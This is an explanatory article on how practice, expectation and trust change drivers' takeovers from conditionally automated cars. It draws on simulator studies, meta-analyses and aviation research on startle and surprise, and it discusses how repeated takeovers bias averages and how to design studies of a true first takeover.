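# How practice, training and trust change drivers' takeovers from automated driving

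## What a takeover demands and what a driver can learn from it

In conditional automation, the car drives without supervision under set conditions, for example on a motorway in good weather, while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. Until then, the person may read, write messages or watch a film. When the car nears a situation beyond its limits, it gives a takeover request, such as a sound and a dashboard icon, and the driver has to stop the other activity and resume manual control. Research on these takeovers has grown steeply since about 2010. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Almost all of these studies used a driving simulator, so most of the evidence concerns people who ran no risk of injury.

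### Level 2, Level 3 and the time budget

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016, which defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. In *levels of automation*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, describes the driver's remaining duty at this level as responding appropriately to a request to intervene. Looking at a phone is therefore misuse of a Level 2 system but may be within the intended use of a Level 3 system.

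The distinction still concerns regulators and motoring clubs. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers must understand the difference between systems that help them drive and systems that drive for them.

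An older set of rules, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), specifies how a takeover should work. It governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation's term for the takeover request is "transition demand". For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before the exit if the driver doesn't react. For an unplanned event (road works, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a truck), the request must come as soon as the system detects it. The car keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car starts a minimum risk maneuver, a gentle braking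 to a standstill, no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, however, the car may start to stop at once. When a collision is imminent, the system itself must brake, with full force if necessary.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point at which the automation can no longer cope. In a routine takeover the driver has ample time and faces no immediate hazard, while in an urgent one the driver has only seconds to avoid a hazard. The boundary between them is partly a matter of convention. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, classifies a risk of collision within eight seconds as high urgency and a time budget of fifteen seconds or more as low urgency.

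Most experiments study urgent takeovers. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which 43 time budgets averaged 6.4 seconds. When it works as designed, a system approved under Regulation 157 should seldom leave a driver only five or six seconds to avoid a wreck. Simulator scenarios that do so are closer to what might happen when a sensor misses something or a component fails. Experimenters have good reason to study such cases, because they are the ones in which a slow driver crashes, but the typical takeover on the road will probably be less urgent.

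### One takeover, step by step

In *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), 32 BMW employees sat in a simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane freeway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. At intervals the participants did a visually demanding task on a tablet, which half of them held in their hands. After about 15 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident that blocked the lane ahead. The accident was five seconds away for half of the drivers and seven seconds away for the others.

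The driver first has to notice the signal and then stop the other task. Under Regulation 157 the car must switch off films and games on its own screens when it issues the request, but this doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld tablet or phone, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices are associated with longer takeover times. Next the driver has to look at the road and understand the situation, which takes more than a glance. The driver must see the stopped vehicles, realize that they block the lane and anticipate how soon the car will reach them. The driver must also check whether anyone is in the next lane, because somebody who has been looking at a tablet for half a minute knows nothing about the traffic behind.

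While still trying to understand the scene, the driver puts their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals. Liang and colleagues report that the time drivers need to get physically ready changes little from one scenario to another, so much of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one must lie in working out what is going on and choosing what to do. In this case drivers could brake hard or swerve into the middle lane, which the experimenters had kept free. Drivers with more time braked less and steered more. Gold and colleagues read heavy braking as a sign that drivers had too little time to decide and were slowing down to gain more.

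After the first maneuver, the driver still has to steady the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analyzed two simulator experiments and found that weaving and speed settled eight to ten seconds after the takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. But it also cites a study in which about a quarter of drivers were out of their lane for more than ten seconds in every minute, for over five minutes. In another study it cites, some drivers pressed the brake and then could do nothing further to prevent a collision.

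### Takeover time and takeover quality

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's resumption of control. The international standard ISO 21959 defines the end as "the start of manual driving", and Liang and colleagues point out that researchers read this in two ways. Some stop timing at the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or a press on the button that switches the automation off. Others wait for the first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than ten percent. Gold and colleagues used these limits to exclude the small, unintended movements people make when they take hold of a wheel.

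The choice of when to stop timing can change the result considerably. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.1 seconds on average and needed another 3.9 seconds to regain control, so the same takeover could be recorded as lasting three seconds or seven. The time needed to regain control also varied far more, from almost nothing to 21 seconds. An experiment that stops timing at the button press could show drivers getting faster with practice without showing whether they were getting any better at driving the car afterwards.

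Takeover time depends on drivers' motivation as well as their ability. The mean times that Zhang and colleagues collected include 0.87 seconds for braking at a conspicuous red stop sign and 19.8 seconds for a request with a sixty-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which median takeover times were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate the two. Averages also hide the drivers who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that their pooled analysis measured time, not quality.

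Takeover quality means how safely and steadily the driver controls the car after resuming. Three measures are common:

- **Smallest time to collision.** Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Researchers take the lowest value during the maneuver.
- **Peak acceleration.** This is the largest acceleration after the request, with braking and sideways forces combined. Tires can transfer only so much force to the road, and a car near that limit becomes unstable.
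- **Standard deviation of lane position.** This describes weaving: the spread of the car's sideways position in its lane over a stretch of road. A deliberate lane change inflates it, so it is informative only where the driver means to stay in lane.

A faster takeover can be a worse one, as this example shows. Two drivers are each travelling at 120 km/h, or 33 meters per second, when they receive a takeover request seven seconds before they would reach a stationary wreck. Another car follows one second behind each of them, and the next lane is free. Driver A brakes hard, at 8 m/s², 1.5 seconds after the request. Driver B looks at the road and the mirror and, three seconds after the request, begins a smooth lane change that moves the car 3.5 meters sideways over the next three seconds.

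| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Smallest time to collision with the wreck | 5.5 s | about 2.5 s |
| Peak acceleration | 8 m/s² | about 2.4 m/s² |
| Outcome | stops in lane, over 100 m short of the wreck | passes the wreck |

Driver A does better on takeover time and on the smallest time to collision, but stops in a live traffic lane within 69 meters of touching the brake. If the driver behind needs one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², that car needs 126 meters to stop but has only 103, so it hits A from behind. Liang and colleagues make a related objection to using the smallest time to collision on its own, since drivers often achieve a comfortable value by braking abruptly.

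In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers with five seconds to take over braked after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds for those with seven. But the five-second group checked their mirrors and blind spot less often, and three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Their peak accelerations averaged 6.8 m/s², compared with 5.7 for the seven-second group, though with only 28 drivers with usable data, this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups differed much more clearly from people who had been driving manually all along, who avoided the same accident with peaks of 2.9 and 1.8 m/s².

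### Four things that repetition may change

Gold and colleagues gave each participant a single takeover in the test drive so that learning would not affect the comparison. The studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled support this precaution, because drivers who had been through a takeover earlier in the same experiment were quicker on average. It is harder to establish what these drivers had learned, because at least four things can change between one takeover and the next.

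The simplest thing a driver can learn is the motor routine: where to put the tablet, how to find the wheel and pedals without looking, and which button to press. If practice improves this routine, the time between the first glance at the road and the first touch of the wheel should shrink, and the first steering movements should become smoother. Both gains should appear whatever the reason for the request, because the driver's hands make the same movements for a motorway exit as for a wreck.

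Drivers also build a model of the system: what it can handle, what makes it hand back control, how long it keeps driving after the request and what ends the automation. Some of this is far from obvious. Regulation 157, for example, lists braking as a way to deactivate the system, provided the driver is holding the wheel. Drivers with a better model should make fewer mistakes, such as waiting for the car to brake on its own or stopping when they could have changed lanes, and should answer questions about the system more accurately. These benefits should be limited to the situations the model covers. A driver who has learned that the car hands back control where lane markings end may be no better prepared for a failed sensor.

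A driver can also learn to expect a request, which takes no new skill or knowledge of the system, only a sense that another request is likely soon. This expectation would show mostly before the request, in more frequent glances at the road and less attention to the tablet, and then in a quicker first look when the tone sounds. Drivers can also come to expect a particular hazard. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model from six simulator experiments and found that repetition was one of the significant predictors of takeover time. In all six, the hazard was a pair of crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so a driver who meets that scene a second time may simply recognize it.

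Trust, the willingness to rely on the system, can rise or fall. After several takeover requests that came in good time, a driver may trust the car more, look at the road less and respond less urgently. After a frightening request, the same driver may keep a hand near the wheel or take over without being asked. Researchers can measure some of these changes through questionnaires, glances at the road and unprompted takeovers. A loss of trust can be mistaken for a gain in skill when takeover time falls only because the driver has stopped using the automation as intended.

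If a driver's takeover time drops from 3.5 seconds to 2.5 between two requests ten minutes apart, any of the four could be responsible, and brake and steering records alone cannot show which. Eye tracking before the request helps to detect expectation, although a wary driver who distrusts the car glances around in much the same way. A new kind of hazard at the last takeover tests whether the driver has learned more than to recognize the earlier one, and a long, uneventful drive before it gives the expectation time to fade. Most of these precautions make an experiment longer or larger, but they matter because the four may not last equally long. Knowledge of what the request means might survive months without a request, while an expectation built up over an hour of frequent requests probably would not.

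Drivers in laboratory studies usually receive frequent takeover requests. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023), each of 40 drivers made four emergency takeovers with time budgets of three or five seconds. In both experiments that Gruden and colleagues analyzed, drivers took over four times per scenario. A commuter with a Level 3 car may make a routine takeover at every motorway exit but face an urgent one only once in years, or never. Experiments can show that drivers handle the fourth urgent takeover better than the first; the poorer first response is called the first-failure effect. Whether this learning lowers risk on the road depends on how many of the urgent takeovers there involve drivers who have had none before, or none recently enough to have kept the benefit.

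## How much worse the first takeover is than later ones

Concern about the first failure of an automated system began in aviation, where pilots spend long periods overseeing equipment that hardly ever fails. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks to do detected substantially fewer failures when the reliability was constant. People who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. The researchers called the lapse automation-induced complacency.

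Many real systems fail so rarely that an operator may see only one failure. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested this case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. Participants worked for 30 minutes on a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or a complex one combined with other tasks. In the simple and combined conditions, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. With the complex task alone, they noticed it equally well at either time. People may therefore stay alert when the monitoring itself is demanding, and lose track when it is dull or when something else needs their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Reading messages in a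 Level 3 car, which drivers are allowed to do while the automation is driving, creates this competition.

The idea of a first-failure effect grew out of this work, but the single-failure experiment supports only part of it. Molloy and Parasuraman varied when the failure came, not how many failures a person had already seen, so they could not show that people would have handled a second one better. Their participants also had to notice the failure unaided, whereas a Level 3 car alerts its driver with a takeover request. If the first takeover is still worse than later ones, much of the difference must come from what the driver does after the request.

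### Startle and surprise

Research on pilots also offers an explanation of what goes wrong after an alarm. In *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) proposed a model based on startle and surprise, two reactions that people often confuse.

Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a gunshot. Landman (2019), in a doctoral thesis, puts the first measurable responses at 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. The person blinks, their face and neck muscles contract, and they stop what they were doing. If the threat is real, the stress remains and makes it harder to keep to a plan or ignore distractions. Landman cites work by Thackray in which pilots were worse at a tracking task for at least 30 seconds after a startling stimulus.

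Surprise is a slower response than startle, and it occurs when an event contradicts a person's expectations and they can't immediately explain it. Landman and colleagues describe pilots as relying on "frames", which are knowledge from earlier experience about how a situation develops and what to do in it. When an observation doesn't fit the frame, the pilot has to adapt the frame or switch to another one. In their model, many poor responses result from a failure to do this, and startle and stress make it harder.

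Startle and surprise can occur separately. Lightning during a thunderstorm can startle a pilot who expects it, and a puzzling change of autopilot mode may cause only surprise. An autopilot that suddenly shuts off can cause both, according to an Inside Science account of the model. This is probably the closest thing in aviation to an urgent takeover request. Pilots report surprise more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites an analysis of incident reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle.

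In a car, a loud tone could startle even a driver who knows what it means. Surprise would depend on what the driver believed beforehand. Someone who thinks the car can handle anything on a motorway has to give up that belief before deciding what to do about a wreck. Landman explains that startle weakens when the same stimulus recurs within a short time but recovers after a period without it. A driver who no longer flinches at the third takeover request in an hour may therefore flinch again at one a year later.

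Landman had twenty airline pilots recover from an aerodynamic stall in a simulator, both when they expected it and when they didn't. The pilots had just had refresher training, yet they followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall was unexpected. They also reported more surprise and confusion. Their heart rates didn't differ significantly, so greater bodily stress is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In both conditions, all twenty immediately tried to roll the wings level, contrary to the procedure. Expecting the stall helped them apply their training but did not suppress this instinctive reaction. For driver training, this means that good performance when a driver expects a takeover request is weak evidence of how well they will handle an unexpected one.

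A newer experiment found a larger role for startle. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots fly eight short simulator scenarios, six of which included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. The more startled they reported being, the more slowly they answered, but surprise was not significantly associated with their speed.

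This result is weaker evidence against the importance of surprise than it looks. Chen and colleagues defined startle and surprise for the pilots before the flights and gave them a questionnaire about both after every scenario. After two or three scenarios, few pilots can have expected the next one to be uneventful. The researchers themselves expected that it would be hard to surprise enough of them. They also measured how fast pilots handled spoken numbers, which is a different task from choosing the right maneuver.

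### What expectation is worth in ordinary braking

Braking times in manual driving give a rough idea of what expectation alone is worth, because the driver already has control of the car. The best-known figures come from a review that Green published in 2000. Markkula and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, summarize his estimates as follows:

- 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when the driver fully anticipates the event;
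- 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events, such as the brake lights of the car ahead;
- 1.5 seconds for surprising events, such as something suddenly entering the car's path.

On these figures, a surprised driver needs about twice as long as a prepared one. The difference is 0.75 to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 26 meters. But expectation may not account for the whole difference, because the events also differ, and brake lights are easier to interpret than an object entering the road.

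A cleaner method is to test the same people with and without warning, so that differences between drivers don't affect the comparison. Johansson and Rumar, in *Drivers' brake reaction times*, first measured the reaction times of a large group of drivers who knew they would have to brake. They then tested a small group repeatedly, both in this situation and in a surprise situation, and used the ratio between the two times to correct the large group's results. However, drivers who have already been through the surprise test know what may happen, just not when, so the correction could be too small for drivers who expect nothing.

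A more basic objection is that Green's values take too little account of urgency. Zhang and colleagues cite Summala, who argued in the same year that drivers do not always need to react as soon as they can. Visual Expert, a website that discusses research on drivers' reaction times, describes Wood and Zhang's study of real crashes and near-crashes, in which drivers reacted fastest in the most severe crashes, probably because those were the most urgent. Surprised drivers can also respond faster than Green's 1.5 seconds. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean response to an unexpected object of about 1.1 seconds in four coordinated studies. With that value, expecting the event saves only 0.35 to 0.4 seconds. A fair range for the effect of expectation is therefore a third of a second to 0.8 seconds, before adding any effect of automation.

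### The gap between the first and second takeover

The best estimate for takeovers comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared first and second takeovers within the same studies. The second takeover was 1.00 second faster on average. Some studies had drivers take over twice in one session, while others repeated the same scenario in a second session. The average takeover time across all the studies and conditions the researchers pooled was 2.72 seconds, so the difference is more than a third of a typical takeover time. A car at 120 km/h travels 33 meters in that extra second.

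Few of the other factors they examined made a larger difference:

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | six or more |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower | six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | six or more |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | six or more |
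| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster | five or fewer |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower | six or more |

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies, but only a small fraction allowed a comparison of first and second takeovers. The one-second figure is therefore based on between six and 17 studies, because none of their within-study comparisons used more than 17 and their statistical test could not have produced a significant result with fewer than six. Each study counted equally, whether it had about 20 participants or more than 100.

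In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues attribute the finding about repetition to all three of their methods, but only the within-study comparison tested it. The other two, a correlation across studies and a statistical model that combined both approaches, used 18 variables, and repetition was not one of them. The effect of holding a device, by contrast, appeared in all three analyses.

Part of the gap between first and second takeovers may come from drivers getting used to the simulator rather than learning to take over. Pooling studies can't remove this problem, because a first takeover always comes before a second, so researchers can't reverse the order as they can with most conditions.

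Other features of the data could make one second an underestimate. Zhang and colleagues note that the means leave out drivers who never reacted. If such failures are more common the first time, which seems likely, the published averages omit some of the worst first takeovers. The researchers also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the mean was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so first takeovers are probably more variable as well as slower, and the slowest drivers may lag by far more than a second. All these figures measure how quickly drivers took over, not how well they did it.

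Drivers who could foresee a request, from a regular schedule or from the traffic and weather, took over 0.54 seconds faster, and the braking research suggests a similar range. Expectation might therefore explain about half of the one-second gap between first and later takeovers. This is a rough comparison between different studies, some of them of manual driving, but if it is right, about half of the improvement could disappear when requests are months apart.

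The one-second estimate still depends on studies that Zhang and colleagues had found by December 2018. Liang and colleagues' June 2026 review covers articles published up to 2025, but they did not recalculate effect sizes because they regarded earlier meta-analyses as rigorous enough. Their review therefore does not independently confirm the gap.

### How averages hide the first takeover

Zhang and colleagues report that in 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers took part in more than one condition. This is an efficient way to compare, say, two warning sounds, but it usually means that each driver takes over several times. The researchers repeat a caution from Green's review of braking that most studies there also gave participants several trials and so probably recorded shorter response times.

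A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a driver's first takeover is *d* seconds slower than each later one, and that the driver takes over *n* times in all. The average is then shorter than the first takeover by

*d* × (*n* − 1) / *n*.

If a driver's first takeover takes one second longer than each later one, the average understates the first takeover time by 0.5 seconds over two takeovers, 0.75 seconds over four and 0.9 seconds over ten. If drivers keep improving after the second takeover, the average understates it by more. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds also understates the first takeover time, because many of the takeovers it includes were not the drivers' first.

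Randomizing the order of the conditions spreads the first takeovers evenly between them, so neither warning sound has an unfair advantage. But takeovers with both sounds still appear faster than they would be for a driver who has never had a takeover request.

Averages can distort crash rates even more. Suppose 40 drivers each take over four times in a simulator. Eight crash the first time, and one crashes on each of the three later occasions. Counting all the takeovers together gives 11 crashes in 160, or about 7 percent, but the rate for the first takeover is 20 percent. Reporting the first takeover separately would avoid this mistake without requiring extra data, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish takeover times for every event.

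### Testing a true first encounter

Reporting the first takeover separately helps only if it really is a first encounter, which is hard to arrange in an experiment. Volunteers for a study of automated driving already suspect that something unusual will happen. Landman makes the same point about pilots, who do not expect an uneventful flight in a simulator. For ethical reasons, researchers must also tell people about possibly unpleasant experiences, such as startle, before they agree to take part, and must not mislead them into feeling unsafe. No simulator study can therefore reproduce the surprise of a real emergency, and even a well-designed test is likely to make first takeovers look somewhat better than they would be on the road.

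Researchers can still avoid telling participants more than necessary before the test. They can recruit for a study of travel in automated cars, without mentioning takeovers in the title. In the consent form, they can warn that sudden events are possible without describing them or revealing when they will happen. In the instructions, they should explain what a takeover request looks and sounds like, because a car owner could learn this from the manual, but they should not reveal that one will occur during the drive. After the test, they should tell participants what they withheld and why.

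Participants need a practice drive to get used to the simulator's steering and brakes, and to switching the automation on. But if that drive includes a takeover request, one of the forms of preparation that Hergeth and colleagues studied in 2017, the first takeover analyzed is the participant's second. Switching the automation off by choice also rehearses some of the movements of a takeover, so researchers should say so if participants practiced it.

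The next step is a long stretch in which nothing happens. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, a study of manual driving, is a good model. Participants drove their own cars on real roads as they usually would. A long preliminary drive put them at ease, and they had no reason to expect anything unusual when the braking incident came. A takeover study also has to avoid accidental clues. If participants always start a tablet task shortly before a takeover request, they may learn to treat the task as a warning. Chen and colleagues' unexpected events always came during a block of spoken numbers, so they added blocks without events to avoid this problem.

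Each driver should contribute one analyzed event. Researchers can include further takeovers if they report them separately. This design requires a larger sample because, as Landman notes, a single event per session leaves researchers little means of averaging out chance variation. If takeover times vary between drivers with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a study comparing two groups needs about 35 drivers in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-second difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a half-second difference, it needs about 140 in each.

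One of the groups should drive manually throughout and meet the same hazard at the same place as the others. Only this comparison, which Gold and colleagues also made, shows how much of the difficulty comes from automation rather than from the hazard. To measure the first-failure effect, the researchers also need two groups that use automation for equally long before the final hazard. One of these groups should have an earlier takeover, involving a different hazard. Since both groups spend equally long in the simulator, a difference between them comes from the earlier takeover rather than from getting used to the equipment.

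Finally, the researchers should check whether the event was a surprise. In the questionnaire that Chen and colleagues used, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I did not see it coming." Participants should complete it only after the analyzed takeover, since being asked about surprise makes them more wary. Some will say they had been expecting something to go wrong. The researchers should decide how to treat these drivers before collecting data, because excluding them afterwards could make the first takeover look worse than it was.

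## Measuring improvement within one session

Once researchers have measured a true first takeover, they can give the same drivers more takeovers and see how much they improve. Plotting performance against the number of takeovers a driver has done gives a learning curve. Its shape matters for safety because it shows how many takeovers drivers need before further practice adds little. However, the curve doesn't show whether drivers have become better at taking over or have only got used to the simulator, the hazard or the timing of the requests.

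### Fitting a learning curve

The simplest learning curve is logarithmic:

*T*(*n*) = *a* + *b* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of the takeover, counting from one, and *T*(*n*) is the average performance at that takeover, such as the takeover time in seconds. Because ln 1 is zero, *a* is the time for the first takeover. The slope *b* is negative if drivers get faster. Each doubling of *n* changes the time by 0.69 × *b*, so drivers gain as much between the first and second takeovers as between the tenth and twentieth.

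Researchers can also use a power curve:

*T*(*n*) = *c* + *d* / *n*ᵏ

In this formula, *c* is the time drivers would approach with endless practice, *d* is how much longer the first takeover takes, and *k* sets how fast this extra time shrinks.

Suppose a group's average takeover times are 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.7 seconds. To fit the logarithmic curve, a researcher replaces each *n* with its logarithm and finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the four points. The result is 3.466 − 0.586 ln *n*. Fitting the power curve usually takes a computer search for the best values of *c*, *d* and *k*, but 2.5 + 1/*n* is very close to these four times.

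| Takeover | Observed time | Logarithmic curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 s | 3.47 s | 3.50 s |
| 2 | 3.00 s | 3.06 s | 3.00 s |
| 3 | 2.80 s | 2.82 s | 2.83 s |
| 4 | 2.70 s | 2.65 s | 2.75 s |
| 20 | not measured | 1.71 s | 2.55 s |

These drivers become 0.8 seconds faster over four takeovers, and 0.5 seconds of that improvement comes between the first and the second. The logarithmic curve puts half of the improvement in that first step, and the power curve puts two-thirds there. Both curves fit the four observations to within 0.06 seconds, but their predictions for the twentieth takeover differ by more than 0.8 seconds. Four takeovers per driver are therefore too few to show where improvement levels off. The logarithmic curve never levels off, and at large enough *n* it gives a negative takeover time, so it can describe only a limited range of takeovers.

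Extrapolating back to the first takeover is just as risky. If the practice drive includes a takeover, the data begin at the second one (*n* = 2), and the researcher has to infer the largest change, between the first and second takeovers, from the smaller changes that follow.

### What 753 takeovers show

Gold's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (2016), estimated the effect of repetition alongside other influences. It combines data from 753 takeovers by 203 people in six simulator experiments, including the one with BMW employees described earlier. In each takeover, a broken-down vehicle blocked the car's lane on a motorway. Time budgets ranged from 5 to 7.8 seconds and traffic from 0 to 30 vehicles per kilometer.

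Gold fitted a regression for each measure of performance, an equation that estimates what each factor contributes when the others stay the same. For takeover time, the main part of the final equation is

*T* = 2.07 + 0.33 × time budget − 0.57 × ln *n*,

with further terms for traffic, lane and age. The coefficient of −0.57 means that drivers are about 0.40 seconds faster at their fourth takeover than at their second. For the smallest time to collision, the coefficient of ln *n* is 0.43 for drivers who braked and 0.52 for those who didn't, so drivers kept a larger margin as they gained practice.

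Braking and crashing are yes-or-no outcomes, for which Gold modeled the odds: the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The coefficients of ln *n* are −1.12 for the logarithm of the odds of braking and −1.28 for that of a crash. The effects are easier to compare over realistic changes:

| Measure | Fourth takeover instead of the second | One more second of time budget | 15 vehicles per km instead of an empty road |
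|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.40 s shorter | 0.33 s longer | 1.5 s longer |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.3 to 0.4 s longer | 0.5 to 0.7 s longer | 1.2 to 1.3 s shorter |
| Odds of braking | 54% lower | 55% lower | about twice as high |
| Odds of a crash | 59% lower | no significant effect | more than 40 times as high |

Traffic has by far the strongest effect. Two more takeovers reduce braking about as much as an extra second of time budget, but they increase the minimum time to collision by less.

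The table also shows that drivers with more practice take over sooner and stay further from the obstacle, as one would expect if they had become more competent. This suggests that they were not simply hurrying, since drivers with a shorter time budget take over sooner but come closer to the obstacle.

Practice reduces the probability of a crash more when there is other traffic. On an empty road, Gold's equation gives a crash probability of 0.7 percent at the second takeover and 0.3 percent at the fourth. With ten vehicles per kilometer, the probabilities are about 11 and 5 percent. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the simulated traffic never made room for a driver who was changing lanes, as real drivers might. The estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on 35 crashes and the effect of repetition is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Gold attributes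 the lack of a significant effect of time budget to the small number of crashes and the untested combinations of conditions.

### How far to trust the coefficients

Gold chose the logarithmic form in advance, based on learning theory, and the data test it only weakly. All repetition counts from 9 to 20 come from one experiment with 24 participants, while the other experiments cover roughly the second to the fourth takeover. That experiment also had the longest time budget and no other traffic. As a result, repetition and time budget are correlated across the data (0.62), and Gold warns that the regression may overstate the effect of both on takeover time.

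The data don't include any driver's first takeover, because every driver had been through at least one before the test drive. If the logarithmic curve held from the start, the first takeover would be 0.40 seconds slower than the second. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found a gap of one second. The studies differ in many ways, but the larger gap is consistent with drivers improving more between the first and second takeovers than a logarithmic curve predicts. Gold's equation may therefore overestimate how well an unpracticed driver will perform.

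Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, checked models of this kind against 729 takeovers from five other experiments. They found that the models predicted takeover time, time to collision and crash probability accurately, and braking moderately well. But a model can predict these outcomes well because its coefficients for traffic and time budget are accurate, even if its coefficient for repetition is wrong.

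One comparison in the dissertation does test repetition. In an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, 110 people had two takeovers in the main drive, and some of them had already practiced two in the introductory drive. Gold's equations imply that the practiced drivers should have been 0.49 seconds faster, but the actual difference was 0.27 seconds. The equations also imply less braking and a longer smallest time to collision with practice, but about 78 percent of drivers braked in both groups, and the smallest time to collision averaged 3.28 seconds in both. Gold attributes the similar times to collision largely to how well the unpracticed drivers did at their second takeover. That would fit a large improvement after the first takeover and little afterward. The evidence that practice makes takeovers faster is therefore firmer than the evidence that it makes them safer.

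Even where the coefficients are right, they describe average changes across a group of drivers. Gold's predictions of takeover time are typically off by about 0.8 seconds, twice the gain between the second and fourth takeovers. When Gold added a term for each driver, the model explained 57 percent of the variation in takeover time, up from 35 percent. A trainer who times one driver twice and sees an improvement of 0.4 seconds has therefore learned very little about that driver.

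### Where in the takeover drivers improve

Gold also measured how long drivers took to look away from a visual task after the takeover request. This averaged 0.47 seconds across 378 takeovers, and repetition had no significant effect on it. If drivers already look up this quickly, practice must save time later, as they work out what is happening, choose a maneuver or start it.

Practiced drivers were less likely to brake, but among those who did, the final model includes no effect of repetition on braking force or sideways acceleration. Drivers who steered without braking steered slightly more gently with practice, by about 0.2 m/s² for each doubling of the number of takeovers. Practice therefore seems to have changed which maneuver drivers chose more than how smoothly they carried it out. None of Gold's measures became significantly worse with repetition.

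Less braking isn't always an improvement. On an empty motorway, a calm lane change is usually better than an emergency stop. In dense traffic, a driver who has learned to steer around wrecks may steer when braking would be safer. Braking has to be judged together with the smallest time to collision, the crash rate and the manoeuvres the traffic allowed.

### How practice changes the value of a signal

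Carmakers use experiments with repeated takeovers to compare warning signals. If drivers learn what a poor signal means after hearing it twice, an average over many takeovers will understate how much a better signal helps a beginner. In *Behavioral Changes to Repeated Takeovers in Highly Automated Driving*, Roche, Somieski and Brandenburg (2019) followed drivers through repeated takeovers while varying the design of the takeover request and the modality of the task drivers did while the car drove itself (whether it occupied the eyes or the ears, for example). Experiments like this can show whether a signal matters as much at a later takeover as at the first.

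A laboratory task provides evidence that the value of a signal can change with practice. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, showed 45 people videos filmed from a moving car. A cue then signalled that they would have to act, and sometimes also whether they would have to change lane or speed. They responded by pressing buttons. In half of the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, which stood in for an interruption such as a phone call.

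People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and in 628 milliseconds after an uninformative one. This advantage was greatest at the start and shrank with practice, but never disappeared. The interruption reduced it from 50 to 37 milliseconds overall, but the reduction was significant only between about one-fifth and one-half of the way through the session, so a researcher who looked only at the first few trials or only at the last would have missed it.

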